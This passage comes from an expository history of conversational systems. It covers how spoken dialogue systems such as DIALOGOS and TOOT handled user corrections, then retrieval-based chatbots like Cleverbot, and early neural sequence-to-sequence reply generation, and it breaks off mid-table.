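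Task systems show users what they have understood by confirming it. In *explicit* confirmation, the program asks a separate question, such as "Do you want to leave from Baltimore?", and the user can reject a mistake by saying "no". In *implicit* confirmation, the program includes what it recognized in its next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Berlin?" This is quicker and sounds more natural, but a user who wanted Bern has to correct the city when the program is expecting a date.

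Some programs choose between the two based on the speech recogniser's confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is that its transcription is correct. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds. If the score is below the first, the program rejects the turn and asks the user to try again. Above the first threshold it confirms explicitly, above the second it confirms implicitly, and above the third it doesn't confirm at all.

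### A train service that could go back

A system with a fixed network of states can handle third-position repair if its designers plan for it. DIALOGOS, a 1990s telephone service for Italian train times, did so with a vocabulary of about 3,500 words, nearly 3,000 of them place names. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a call in which the user wants to go to Roma but the recogniser outputs "Arona". The system replies, "To Arona. What is your point of departure?" The caller says, "I said that I was going to Roma."

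DIALOGOS had asked for a departure city, but the caller gave an arrival city, Roma. Whenever the system asked such a question, it generated a list of possible replies, which included a new arrival city. It could therefore recognize that the caller was rejecting Arona, even without the word "no". It went back to the point where it had recorded the arrival city, replaced Arona with Roma, postponed the question about departure, and asked, "Are you going to Roma?"

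DIALOGOS kept a record of the turns so far and a tree of the contexts in which it had interpreted them, so that it could return to an earlier context. If a new turn did not fit the current context, the program climbed the tree until it reached one that fit. This resembles Weizenbaum's picture of conversation as a tree, but DIALOGOS covered only train journeys. The system could also correct an error several turns old. In another call, it misrecognized "from Pisa at eight" as "Pisa Aeroporto" because the Italian phrases sound alike. The caller didn't notice at first and answered the next question, about the destination. When the system read back the whole journey, the caller said "Pisa Stazione Centrale", and the system changed the station.

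Danieli found that Italian callers often began a correction by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no". A program that searched for negative words would have missed many of these corrections. But DIALOGOS's method depended on the caller saying enough to distinguish a correction from an answer. If the caller had answered the question about departure with only "Roma", DIALOGOS could have taken it as the departure city.

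In a field trial of DIALOGOS, 500 people who had never used a computerised telephone service made three calls each. In the 923 calls evaluated by the time Danieli wrote, 84% of callers got all the information they needed. This was a good result for the technology of the time, and it shows that a system with fixed states can handle corrections. But Danieli reports no trial without the repair mechanism and no separate success rate for calls that contained an error, so we can't tell how much the mechanism helped.

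### What happened to corrections in TOOT

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) examined corrections much more closely. It used recordings of TOOT, an experimental telephone service for American train times built at AT&T. Thirty-nine students, about half of them non-native speakers of English, each had four tasks to complete with one version of the system, which produced 152 dialogues and 2,328 user turns.

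TOOT's recogniser worked from grammars, hand-written descriptions of the sentences a user might say. One large grammar covered every legal sentence, and seven small ones covered particular kinds of answer, such as city names or yes and no. The designers wrote grammars only for the answers they expected, not for corrections. If TOOT asked for a city and the user named one and corrected the departure time in the same sentence, the whole sentence was outside the grammar.

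Two of the researchers marked every turn in which the user was trying to correct an earlier failure. They found 672, or 29% of all turns. Using the same recordings, Hirschberg, Swerts and Litman reported in *Labeling Corrections and Aware Sites in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that TOOT got at least one word wrong in 61% of corrections, compared with 33% of other turns. It got travel details wrong in 53% of corrections and 21% of other turns.

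The result depended heavily on how the user phrased the correction. In each example below, the user is correcting the system after it failed to understand "I want to go to Boston on Sunday".

| What the user did | Example | Share of corrections | TOOT got a word wrong | TOOT got travel details wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the sentence | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 39% | 45% | 45% |
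| Left something out | "I want to go to Boston" | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Rephrased it | "To Boston on Sunday" | 19% | 72% | 65% |
| Added something | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8% | 90% | 88% |
| Added and left out | "I want to arrive Sunday at 8 p.m." | 2% | 93% | 71% |

The figures for wrong words average to about 57% when weighted by the number of corrections of each type, not the reported 61%, so one of them may be a misprint. The figures for travel details do average to the reported 53%.

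TOOT did worst when users tried to help by adding information. Length may explain some of this, since longer turns offer more opportunities for error. Corrections that added information lasted 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 for repetitions and 1.4 for ordinary turns. TOOT's prompts also influenced how users corrected it. After it rejected a turn and asked the user to repeat it, 59% of corrections were repetitions. After it misrecognized a turn without rejecting it, 32% were repetitions, and users most often left something out instead.

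Corrections often came in chains, because a failed correction needed another. The error rate for travel details was 43% on a user's first attempt, 57% on the second and 63% on the third. It was 51% on the fourth, 60% on the fifth and 87% on the sixth, though that last figure comes from only 15 corrections. All four of the eighth attempts failed.

Later attempts were higher in pitch, slower and longer, and Litman and colleagues suggest that these changes made users' speech harder to recognise. This is plausible, but later attempts also came mostly from users whose earlier ones had failed. The voices and place names that TOOT handled badly from the start would make up a growing share of successive attempts, and the error rate would rise even if nobody changed how they spoke.

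TOOT also had trouble detecting its failures. Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, found that it misrecognized corrections much more often than other turns but was no more likely to reject them. As a result, it often replaced one wrong value with another.

### Noticing a correction

Searching for "no" was a poor way to detect trouble in English too. Hirschberg and colleagues marked 708 turns in which users first showed that they had noticed an error. Only 162 of these (23%) consisted of "no" or a variant by itself. Users also said "no" alone in 122 other turns, often because it was the right answer to a question.

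Litman and colleagues got much better results by training a program to produce rules from many clues at once. One of its rules labelled a turn as a correction if it lasted at least 3.9 seconds, was silent for no more than about 54% of that time, and followed a turn that the recogniser had scored as doubtful. This rule picked out 153 corrections, with ten false alarms. The best set of rules misclassified 15.7% of turns, compared with 29% for calling every turn ordinary and 25.7% for treating every turn after a rejection as a correction.

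The rules found about 71% of the corrections, and about three quarters of the turns they picked out were corrections. A version that used only information from the speech recogniser did about as well, so existing systems could have adopted the method without new equipment. But the method did only the first of the four jobs. Litman and colleagues left it to later research to identify which earlier turn the user was correcting, or which words in it. Guessing that the error had just occurred would have been a good start, since 89% of the turns in which users first noticed an error came immediately after it.

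### The strictest version worked best

Litman and colleagues compared three of TOOT's versions in detail. The strictest asked one question at a time and confirmed each answer explicitly. A mixed version allowed some open requests and confirmed answers implicitly. The freest let users give any details in any order, even if the system had asked about something else, and did not confirm them along the way.

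| | One question at a time, explicit confirmation | Mixed, implicit confirmation | User leads, no confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 13.4 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| Misrecognised turns per task | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrections per task | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Misrecognised corrections per task | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| User satisfaction, out of 40 | 31.25 | 24 | 22.1 |
| Would use again, out of 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

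The strict version needed fewer corrections and recognised them more reliably. The figures in the table imply that it misrecognised about 23% of its corrections, against roughly 70% for each of the others, probably because it hardly ever received an unexpected one. If it misheard "Baltimore" as "Boston", it asked whether the user wanted to leave from Boston, the user said "no", and it asked for the city again. The correction was then another plain answer to the same question, which TOOT already had a grammar for. Three quarters of corrections in this version were repetitions, compared with 37% in the other two.

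The freer versions could also force users to start over. In one call, a user asked for a train from Baltimore to New York on Sunday at 8:30 in the evening. After asking for both cities again, TOOT offered to search for trains that day at any time. The user said "No", and TOOT returned to "How may I help you?" The user repeated the whole request, and the same thing happened. TOOT had the two cities right, but "no" rejected the entire journey. Such restarts made up 42% of corrections in the mixed version, 31% in the freest and none in the strict one. TOOT misrecognised 77% of them, compared with 65% of the turns that opened a task.

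Users gave the strict version the highest ratings, even though it took nearly two more turns per task than the mixed one. Each person used only one version, but the difference in satisfaction is large. People evidently found it less annoying to answer an extra yes-or-no question than to struggle to correct a wrong date.

TOOT's strict version was the most rigid of the three and the most successful, so rigid structure does not always make conversations worse. It is unclear how much asking one question at a time helped and how much explicit confirmation did, because the three versions varied both at once. Either way, the method depended on having a short list of questions. It would hardly work for a conversation about films, where the program would have to ask the user to confirm every opinion before moving on.

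### Speech recognition or dialogue structure

Some of TOOT's problems came only from the sound of users' speech and would not affect a chatbot that people type to. People correcting a machine often speak louder, slower and with exaggerated pitch, as in "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston". Researchers call this *hyperarticulation*, and the speech recognisers of the time were not built to handle it. Litman and colleagues heard it in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. TOOT misrecognised 70% of the hyperarticulated corrections and 52% of the other corrections.

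If TOOT had handled every correction as well as those without audible hyperarticulation, its error rate on corrections would have fallen from 61% to 52%, compared with 33% on other turns. By this rough estimate, audible hyperarticulation accounts for about a third of the 28-percentage-point gap between corrections and other turns.

The remaining two thirds are a mixture. Even corrections that sounded normal to the researchers differed measurably from other turns in length, loudness and speed, which may have caused recognition errors. Other corrections contained sentences that no grammar covered. Litman and colleagues did not count these, so the size of each group is unknown.

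The two causes are also difficult to separate because a gap in the grammar can look like misheard speech. In one call, a user asked to leave at "Eight o'clock A M", and TOOT asked whether they wanted to leave around 10:00 pm. The user replied, "Eight o'clock", and TOOT repeated the question. If TOOT was using its yes/no grammar, as most versions did after such a question, the recogniser could not have produced "eight o'clock" however clearly the user spoke. TOOT asked for the time again only after the user said "No".

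Corrections can also fail in typed conversation, where sound isn't a problem. In *Discourse over Discourse*, Seals and Shalin (2023) give the example of a user who types, "I want to book a ticket to Newark, sorry New York". The chatbot replies that there are multiple destinations and lists only places called Newark. Seals and Shalin invented this exchange, inspired by real systems, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. But the failure is easy to reproduce with Jurafsky and Martin's sample grammar for flight requests, which defines a destination as the word "to" followed by a city. If the list of cities includes both names, the grammar matches "to Newark" but has no rule that connects "sorry New York" to the destination slot.

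Schegloff and his colleagues would recognise this as the most ordinary kind of repair, in which a speaker corrects a slip before finishing the turn. The user even gives the new city and marks the correction with an apology. A rule that takes the last city in the sentence would work here, but it would send a user who typed "Newark, not New York" to New York. Seals and Shalin would accept a chatbot that asked which city the user meant, but it would still have to detect that the sentence contains two candidates for one slot.

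## Retrieving replies from stored conversations, 2000–2019

Recorded conversations between people looked like a way to cover open-domain talk without listing in advance what users might bring up. Each recorded exchange pairs a message with a reply that somebody thought suitable, so it can replace a hand-written A.L.I.C.E. category. Recordings of whole conversations also contain the sequences of turns that rule writers could not cover. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, Ji, Lu and Li (2014) wrote that building systems by hand took a lot of work and still covered too little, while social media now supplied enormous numbers of conversations.

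### Jabberwacky and Cleverbot

The British programmer Rollo Carpenter had the idea in 1982 and put it online in the mid-1990s as Jabberwacky, which he later renamed Cleverbot. The program's website described most chatbots as "rule-bound and finite" and Jabberwacky as having no hard-coded rules (quoted in Rettberg, 2004, *Jabberwacky*).

*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), published by Carpenter's company Existor, explains how Cleverbot can start with no stored conversations. If the first user types "hello", the program stores it as a way to open a conversation and answers "hello", the only reply it has. If the user then types "how are you?", the program stores that as something people say after "hello", which gives it two possible replies. By 2016 Cleverbot had taken part in an estimated 7 or 8 billion exchanges, and it searched 279 million of them when choosing a reply. Nobody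 had to write rules for a new language. Cleverbot could not fully process Greek script until late 2014, but by October 2015 its users had supplied nearly 40,000 lines of Greek.

Cleverbot compares the whole current conversation with stored ones, but it can't rely on exact matches. In a sample of 50 million lines averaging about three words each, roughly 18 million occurred only once. Whole messages evidently vary much more than the opening words Wallace counted.

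In 2006 a version of the program named Joan won the Loebner Prize after 25-minute conversations with each of four judges. MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) printed an extract in which Joan implies that she is 26 years old and, two replies later, gives her age as 9,432. Each reply is a passable answer to the message before it, but the stored replies came from thousands of people of different ages. One judge found Joan more coherent than the other programs, though still obviously a program. Another complained that none of the programs could keep a conversation flowing for long.

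Carpenter thought more data would fix this. Joan's store held several million utterances, and he wanted at least ten times as many. He got them, but in 2016 Existor admitted that Cleverbot could still change the subject suddenly and that it forgot users' names and preferences.

Cleverbot's best-known result is a score of 59.3% in a Turing test at a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011. According to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*, the score comes from 1,334 votes that rated conversations from 0 to 10 for how human they seemed, although Live Science reported it as the share of people the program had fooled. The human participants scored 63.3%, so Cleverbot did very well. However, the test is weak evidence of how it handles long conversations. Each chat lasted four minutes, according to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), and the test version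 made 42 searches for each reply, compared with three on the public website.

Many people talked to Cleverbot at length. In one year, 2.8 million conversations on Existor's sites reached their hundredth exchange, out of 69 million visits. As with DOCTOR and A.L.I.C.E., long conversations don't mean that the program kept track of what people said. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) describes a user who argued for almost an hour and a half with MGonz, a rule-based program from 1989 that replied with insults when it found no cue in a message.

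Visitors could also correct Jabberwacky when it gave an odd reply, as Mind Hacks' *Beware the Jabberwack, my son* (2005) reported. Like ELIZA's teaching mode, these corrections improved the program's material for later conversations but did not help it keep track of the current one.

### "No, the other one"

Existor's article leaves out the formula that Cleverbot uses to compare lines. Academic researchers usually started from *TF-IDF*, a standard method in search engines. It weights each word in a text by multiplying the number of times the word occurs there (term frequency) by a measure of how rare it is in the whole store (inverse document frequency). A common way to measure rarity is to divide the number of stored messages by the number that contain the word, then take the logarithm of the result.

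Suppose a user complains of a sore knee, the chatbot asks "The left one?" and the user types "No, the other one." The store holds a million messages, with these invented counts:

| Word | Messages that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the | 500,000 | 0.3 |
| was | 200,000 | 0.7 |
| no | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| one | 50,000 | 1.3 |
| other | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| funnier | 1,000 | 3.0 |

To compare two messages, the program multiplies each shared word's weight in one message by its weight in the other, then adds up the products. It divides this sum by the length of each message, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result, called cosine similarity, ranges from 0 for messages with no words in common to 1 for messages with the same words.

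The stored message "The other one was funnier" shares "the", "other" and "one" with the user's message, which gives 0.3² + 2.0² + 1.3² = 5.78. The two lengths are 2.60 and 3.91, so the similarity is 5.78 / (2.60 × 3.91) = 0.57. Another stored message, "My right knee hurts", shares no words with the user's message and scores 0.

Suppose a user mentions a sore knee, the chatbot asks whether it is the left one, and the user answers, "No, the other one." If no other stored message scores higher, the chatbot matches this to "The other one was funnier" and returns what somebody once replied, perhaps "Sequels are never as good." That reply is fluent and made sense in a conversation about a film. A more suitable reply, "Have you tried putting ice on it?", might be stored with the message "My right knee hurts", but that message shares no words with the user's answer. Adding the earlier turns to the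 search brings in "knee", but also "left", which describes the knee the user has just ruled out.

*Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, 2011) tested two retrieval rules based on this kind of weighting. *Message matching* works as in the knee example. *Reply matching* ignores the stored messages and returns the stored reply most similar to the user's message. It depends on people reusing each other's words when they discuss the same subject.

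People judging the replies preferred reply matching to message matching in 58% of cases, though reply matching sounds cruder and Ritter and colleagues had expected message matching to do better. If a user writes "No, the other one" and the store contains an identical reply, reply matching will repeat the user's own words. But message matching can go wrong in two ways. The stored message may not closely resemble the user's, and the stored reply may respond to a part of that message that the user never mentioned. When one person asked for help entering their parents' house in a home makeover contest, message matching returned a story about toilet-training a boy named Troy.

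### Translating a message into a reply

Ritter and colleagues also built a system that composed its replies. They had noticed that a reply often parallels the message. In their example, one person tweets that the soup they are making smells gorgeous, and another bets that it looks delicious too. Ritter and colleagues therefore treated replies as translations of messages, and trained phrase-based translation software on the first two turns of 1.3 million Twitter conversations.

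The system worked in three steps:

1. It collected pairs of phrases of up to four words, one from a message and one from the reply to it, and kept the five million pairs with the strongest statistical association. "Wish me luck" went with "good luck", and "I miss" with "miss you too".
2. Given a new message, it divided the message into phrases and replaced them with their partners, trying many combinations.
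3. It scored each combination on how strongly the phrases were associated, in both directions, and on how probable the result was as a string of words, judging by other people's replies. The weight on this last measure, which kept the output fluent, was 0.5, against 0.2 for each direction of association.

With its default settings, the software mostly repeated the input, answering the tweet about soup with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" A message can have so many sensible replies that few phrases in it reliably predict a different phrase in the reply, but people often repeat each other's words. The word most strongly associated with "soup" in a message is thus "soup" in the reply. Translation software for French and English doesn't have this problem, because the two sides of its data are in different languages.

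Ritter and colleagues removed every pair in which one phrase contained the other. They also penalised the remaining pairs for overlap, which they measured by dividing the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words across the two phrases. "Smells gorgeous" and "smell gorgeous" share one of three distinct words, while "smells gorgeous" and "looks delicious" share none.

Each comparison between two methods used 200 tweets picked at random from a later period. Three paid judges saw each tweet with both replies and chose the better reply, and the majority decided.

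| Method A | Method B | Share of tweets for which judges preferred A |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Message matching | 64.5% |
| Translation | Reply matching | 59.3% |
| Message matching | Reply matching | 42.2% |
| Translation | A random common reply | 88.0% |
| Translation | The actual human reply | 14.5% |

Translation beat both kinds of retrieval, even though its replies were the most likely to contain grammatical errors. Ritter and colleagues concluded that judges cared more about whether a reply fit the details of the message than about its grammar. For a tweet about cycling in heat that might melt the rider into the pavement, translation produced "good luck on your bike ride arc", which is clumsy but on topic. Reply matching returned a question about whether a cup would melt.

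Translation's lead over reply matching is modest. With 200 tweets, the margin of error on 59.3% is about seven points either way, and two judges agreed only about two thirds of the time. The retrieval systems also used the default similarity score of an off-the-shelf search library, so the experiment doesn't show that translation would beat a retrieval system built with equal effort. The human judges preferred translation, but BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a reply shares with the real one, favoured reply matching. Ji and colleagues later mistakenly described the result as a win for translation on BLEU.

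More importantly, every test message opened a conversation, so none was a "yes", a "why?" or a correction. Shin, Sasano and colleagues (2015), in *Context-Dependent Automatic Response Generation Using Statistical Machine Translation Techniques*, showed how the method handled later messages. In their example, someone hears that it is dad's birthday today and answers "What?!" When the method translated only "What?!", without the earlier message, it produced the reply "that".

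To fix this, they added important words from earlier turns to the latest message, so that the software translated "(today birthday) What?!" In a test on 400 Twitter conversations of at most eight turns, judges ranked one version of this system above a copy of Ritter and colleagues' in 287 cases and below it in 81. The system added no words in about half of the cases, so at least 80 or so of the wins must have come from differences in training. The method would also do little for a correction such as "No, the other one." Adding "left" and "knee" would bring the reply back to knees, but the system would not have the sentences that related the two words to each other.

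### Learning which reply fits

Meanwhile, other researchers improved retrieval itself. Ji and colleagues built a store of 618,104 comments on 38,016 posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Instead of choosing between message matching and reply matching, they combined these with other measures in a single score:

score(*q*, (*p*, *r*)) = *ω*<sub>1</sub>*Φ*<sub>1</sub> + *ω*<sub>2</sub>*Φ*<sub>2</sub> + …

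Here *q* is the user's message, *p* is a stored post and *r* is a comment on it. Each *Φ* measures one kind of match between them, and each *ω* is the weight of that measure. To find good weights, Ji and colleagues took 422 messages, retrieved about 30 candidate comments for each, and labelled every candidate as suitable or unsuitable. A program then adjusted the weights so that suitable comments scored higher than unsuitable ones, a method called *learning to rank*.

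| Measures in the score | Share of messages whose top-ranked comment was suitable |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | 48.9% |
| Adding similarity to the original post | 56.7% |
| Adding a learned match between different words | 57.4% |
| Adding word translation, a neural network and topic words | 63.7% |

The later measures corrected some typical errors of TF-IDF. One user wrote about a boat rowing into the sunset off Sicily. TF-IDF ranked a suitable comment about European nights 22nd because it shared no words with the message. A measure that used a table of related words ranked it third. Another user recommended software that even a rookie could learn, and TF-IDF's top two comments came from people who called themselves rookies. A program trained to recognise the main topic of a message gave "rookie" less weight, which moved the comment "A version control tool" from ninth place to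 first.

Even with these gains, more than a third of the top comments were unsuitable. If each turn of a conversation had an independent 63.7% chance of a suitable reply, only about one conversation in 90 would get through ten turns without an unsuitable one. The test was also fairly easy. The stored posts came from a community of Chinese language-technology researchers, so the range of topics was narrower than in open-domain conversation, and each message could be understood without earlier turns.

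A *dual encoder* can take the earlier turns into account. A neural network reads the conversation so far and turns it into a list of numbers, *c*, then does the same for a candidate reply to produce *r*. The probability that the reply belongs to the conversation is

*σ*(*c*<sup>T</sup>*Mr* + *b*)

where training sets the table of numbers *M* and the constant *b*, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because the network learns *c* and *r* from examples, a conversation and a reply can match without sharing a word.

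In 2015 Ryan Lowe and others tested this method on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, nearly a million online chats in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The program received part of a chat and ten candidate replies, one of which was the real next turn and nine of which were picked at random from elsewhere in the data. A dual encoder ranked the real turn first in 60% of cases, compared with 41% for TF-IDF and 10% for guessing.

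A dual encoder has to compress the whole conversation before comparing it with anything, and may lose the one word that matters. The Sequential Matching Network, which Yu Wu and others introduced in 2017, compares first and compresses afterwards. For each earlier turn, it draws up a grid with a row for each word of the turn and a column for each word of the candidate reply. Each cell holds the similarity of the two words:

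*M<sub>ij</sub>* = *e<sub>i</sub>* · *e<sub>j</sub>*

where *e<sub>i</sub>* and *e<sub>j</sub>* are lists of numbers that represent the words. A second grid does the same using representations that take the rest of the sentence into account. One neural network condenses the two grids into a summary of how well the reply matches that turn. Another reads these summaries in the order of the conversation and produces the final score. Yan, in *Chitty-Chitty-Chat Bot*, a survey from 2018, contrasts this with earlier methods that discarded the order of the turns. Order matters for corrections, since "Melbourne" should outweigh "Sydney" only if it came later.

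The Sequential Matching Network ranked the real reply first in 73% of the Ubuntu tests. But the wrong replies in those tests were chosen at random, and they were often easy to reject because they concerned a different problem. Wu and others also tested the network on chats from the Chinese site Douban, using candidate replies that a search engine had found and people had labelled. Its top choice was suitable only about 40% of the time. The two datasets also differ in language and subject, but a working chatbot, as in the Douban test, must choose among replies that all look relevant.

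### What human-written replies offered

Yan reported in 2018 that most commercial chatbots used retrieval because its replies were reliably fluent. In one of Ritter and colleagues' examples, someone tweeted that they could think the impossible is possible. Retrieval by message matching returned "i hope you use those powers for evil . i mean good !", while translation produced the less fluent "i think you can do it , anything is given impossible dreams really specs".

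The retrieved joke is better than anything a template or the translation system was likely to produce. Stored replies can also contain information that nobody separately added to the program. When a user quoted Benjamin Franklin, Ji and colleagues' system found a comment that called him one of the founding fathers of the United States.

Existor filtered most swearing and sexual material out of Cleverbot's store, although its lists were more complete for English than for other languages. Ji and colleagues removed comments of fewer than five Chinese characters, which eliminated many generic replies such as "Wow." The owner of a retrieval program can check every sentence it might produce, although an approved reply can still be wrong for a particular conversation.

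### Other people's details

Better matching reduced errors in which the store held a suitable reply but the system ranked a worse one above it. Ji and colleagues listed some failures of this kind. In one, a user wrote that he had checked and that Wang Fengyi was not his grandfather. The system replied, "Wow, Wang Fengyi is your maternal grandfather." The names matched, but the score gave too little weight to "not". A model that handled negation could have chosen a different reply.

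No ranking method can help if the store contains no suitable reply. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who says that Professor Wang will teach a course next semester. The system found a reply from someone who was jealous and hoped to attend the course one day, but it named Professor Li. Changing the name would have fixed the reply, but the system could only select replies, not edit them. Later *retrieve-and-refine* systems used a neural network to rewrite the stored reply.

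A user can spot a wrong name, but a reply such as "I had the same operation in March" may fit the conversation perfectly even though it describes a stranger's life. The chatbot will probably contradict it later. Using only one person's lines would give the chatbot a consistent identity, but someone who typed a thousand lines a day would need over 750 years to fill a store the size of Cleverbot's.

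The program could instead keep everyone's lines and reject those that conflict with what it has already said. After implying she was 26, Joan would have needed a reply from somebody of about that age. Each further claim about her job, her family or where she lived would narrow the choice. If each claim ruled out nine tenths of the remaining lines that reveal anything about the speaker, six claims would leave only one such line in a million. That is fewer than 300 of Cleverbot's 279 million lines, and one of those would still have to answer the user's latest message. Lines that reveal nothing about the speaker would remain available, so the chatbot would become more evasive as the conversation went on.

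## The case for generating replies with neural networks, 2015

Ji and colleagues' program could only select existing replies, so it could not change "Professor Li" to "Professor Wang" in one. Ritter and colleagues' translation software could write new replies, but it did so clumsily and without access to earlier turns. In the first half of 2015, teams at Huawei, Microsoft and Google published papers on generating replies with neural networks.

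### Why more rules or more data would not be enough

Vinyals and Le, the Google team, objected mainly to the labour that earlier chatbots required. They argued that mapping a message to a suitable reply was so complex that designers had kept to narrow domains and put great effort into choosing which features of a message their programs should use. A network that learned the mapping from examples would need far fewer hand-written rules.

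Shang, Lu and Li (2015), a team at Huawei, criticized both retrieval and translation in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*. They pointed out that a stored reply exists before the user writes anything, so it is hard to adapt to a particular message or a required style. Lu and Li, who had helped build Ji and colleagues' retrieval system, now wrote that even laborious work on matching scores often failed to separate good replies from bad ones. The team considered translation unsuitable in principle because a reply doesn't mean the same thing as the message. When somebody posts that they are having a fish sandwich, one person may object that it is only 11 in the morning, another may say it sounds yummy, and a third may ask which restaurant it came from.

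The Microsoft team's argument is the most relevant to long conversation because it concerns replies that depend on earlier turns. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) give an example in which a reply contains "good luck" because the conversation began with a mention of "your game". Their version of Ritter and colleagues' translation software already stored 160.7 million phrase pairs in a table. To use an earlier turn as well, it would need combinations of three phrases, one each from the earlier turn, the message and the reply. The table would become unmanageably large, and most combinations would be too rare to count reliably.

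The problem, known as *sparsity*, appears even within a single sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, ask what word should follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A program that answered by counting the words that follow that exact string would have to find the string many times, and the entire web does not contain enough text for this.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers instead of keeping a separate count for every phrase. Training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so what the network learns about wishing someone luck before a game can partly carry over to a match or an exam. Researchers proposed learning one function from context to reply, so that training on common combinations of words could also improve replies to rare ones.

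### The sequence-to-sequence model

The design that Vinyals and Le used came from translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, had trained neural networks to turn English sentences into French. Their translations scored 34.8 on BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. In a conversation, the method works as follows:

1. An *encoder* reads the context one word at a time. After each word, it updates its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it computes from the new word and the previous hidden state: *h<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).
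2. The hidden state after the last word, *v*, represents the whole context. Vinyals and Le call it the "thought vector".
3. A *decoder* starts from *v* and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being the first word of the reply.
4. The program chooses a word and feeds it back into the decoder, which computes the probabilities for the next word. The reply is complete when the program chooses a special marker that ends the sentence.

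The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, including the end marker:

*P*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* | context) = *P*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *v*) × *P*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *v*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*y<sub>n</sub>* | *v*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

No computer can score every possible reply, so the program needs a shortcut. *Greedy search* takes the most probable word at each step, but it can miss a more probable reply. Suppose the user types "How are you?" and the decoder gives "I" a probability of 0.5 and "fine" 0.4. Greedy search chooses "I". If it then chooses "am" (0.4), "well" (0.5) and the end marker (0.9), the reply "I am well" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. But if the end marker has a probability of 0.8 after "fine", that one-word reply has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

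*Beam search* keeps several partial replies. At each step it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary, then keeps only the most probable few. Keeping two is enough to find "fine" in this example, and Sutskever and colleagues found that two also gave most of the benefit in translation. Each extra word multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1, so a search for the most probable reply tends to favour short ones.

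The network is trained on recorded conversations. It reads the context, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the reply that a person gave. During training, the decoder predicts each word of the reply from the context and the person's earlier words. When the chatbot is in use, the decoder has to rely on the words it has already generated, so a strange word early in a reply can cause more errors later in it.

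Training can in principle produce a hidden state that records that "it" means Canberra, if this makes the next turn easier to predict. The encoder is also sensitive to word order, so it can learn to tell "Melbourne, not Sydney" from "Sydney, not Melbourne".

However, everything the decoder uses from the context has to fit into the fixed-size vector *v*. Sutskever and colleagues' model represented every sentence with 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. It also had difficulty linking words that were far apart, even though it used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are designed to keep information for longer. Reversing the English sentences, which brought their first words close to the first French ones, raised a single model's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6.

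To give a sequence-to-sequence model the context of a conversation, Vinyals and Le suggested joining all the earlier turns into one long input. But Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) note in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that the latest turn then far outweighs the earlier ones. The model can therefore receive the whole conversation and still make little use of most of it.

### Perplexity

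Researchers usually judge how well such a model predicts text by its *perplexity*. They take text that the model has not seen in training and compute the probability it gives to each word, based on the words before it. If the text has *N* words, then

perplexity = *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

Suppose a model assigns the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose each word from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every word in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

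Perplexity takes little compute and requires no human judges, but it measures how well a model predicts sentences written by people, rather than the quality of the sentences it generates. Shang and colleagues rejected it because it could not properly assess whether a reply was natural or related to the message. It also can't be used to compare a generative model with a retrieval chatbot, because a retrieval chatbot doesn't assign probabilities to words.

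The objection now looks too strong. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which Le co-wrote, found that perplexity correlated strongly with human ratings of how sensible and specific a chatbot was.

### Context from one earlier turn

Sordoni and colleagues collected three-message Twitter exchanges in which one user writes, another answers and the first writes again. They trained neural networks on 4 million of these exchanges to predict the third message from the first two. They then tested the networks on 2,114 other exchanges that human raters had approved as good conversations.

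Their networks were simpler than a sequence-to-sequence model. Two of the three counted the words in the earlier turns, ignoring their order, and compressed the counts into a list of numbers that influenced every word of the reply. One of these two counted the words of the earlier turns and the latest message together. The combined counts could show that a conversation was about a game, but not which of two cities a user was correcting.

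In the experiment, translation and retrieval systems each proposed up to 1,000 candidate replies per message, and the neural networks helped to rank them. The networks did not write replies themselves, despite the word "generation" in the paper's title. Sordoni and colleagues called direct generation "an interesting and potentially promising next step".

They also built a baseline with no neural network, which gave candidates credit for repeating words and short phrases from the earlier turns. Five judges compared each pair of replies. The table gives the difference in average preference for the best network, which also used these word matches, and for replies that people had written:

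| Preferred system | Compared with | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
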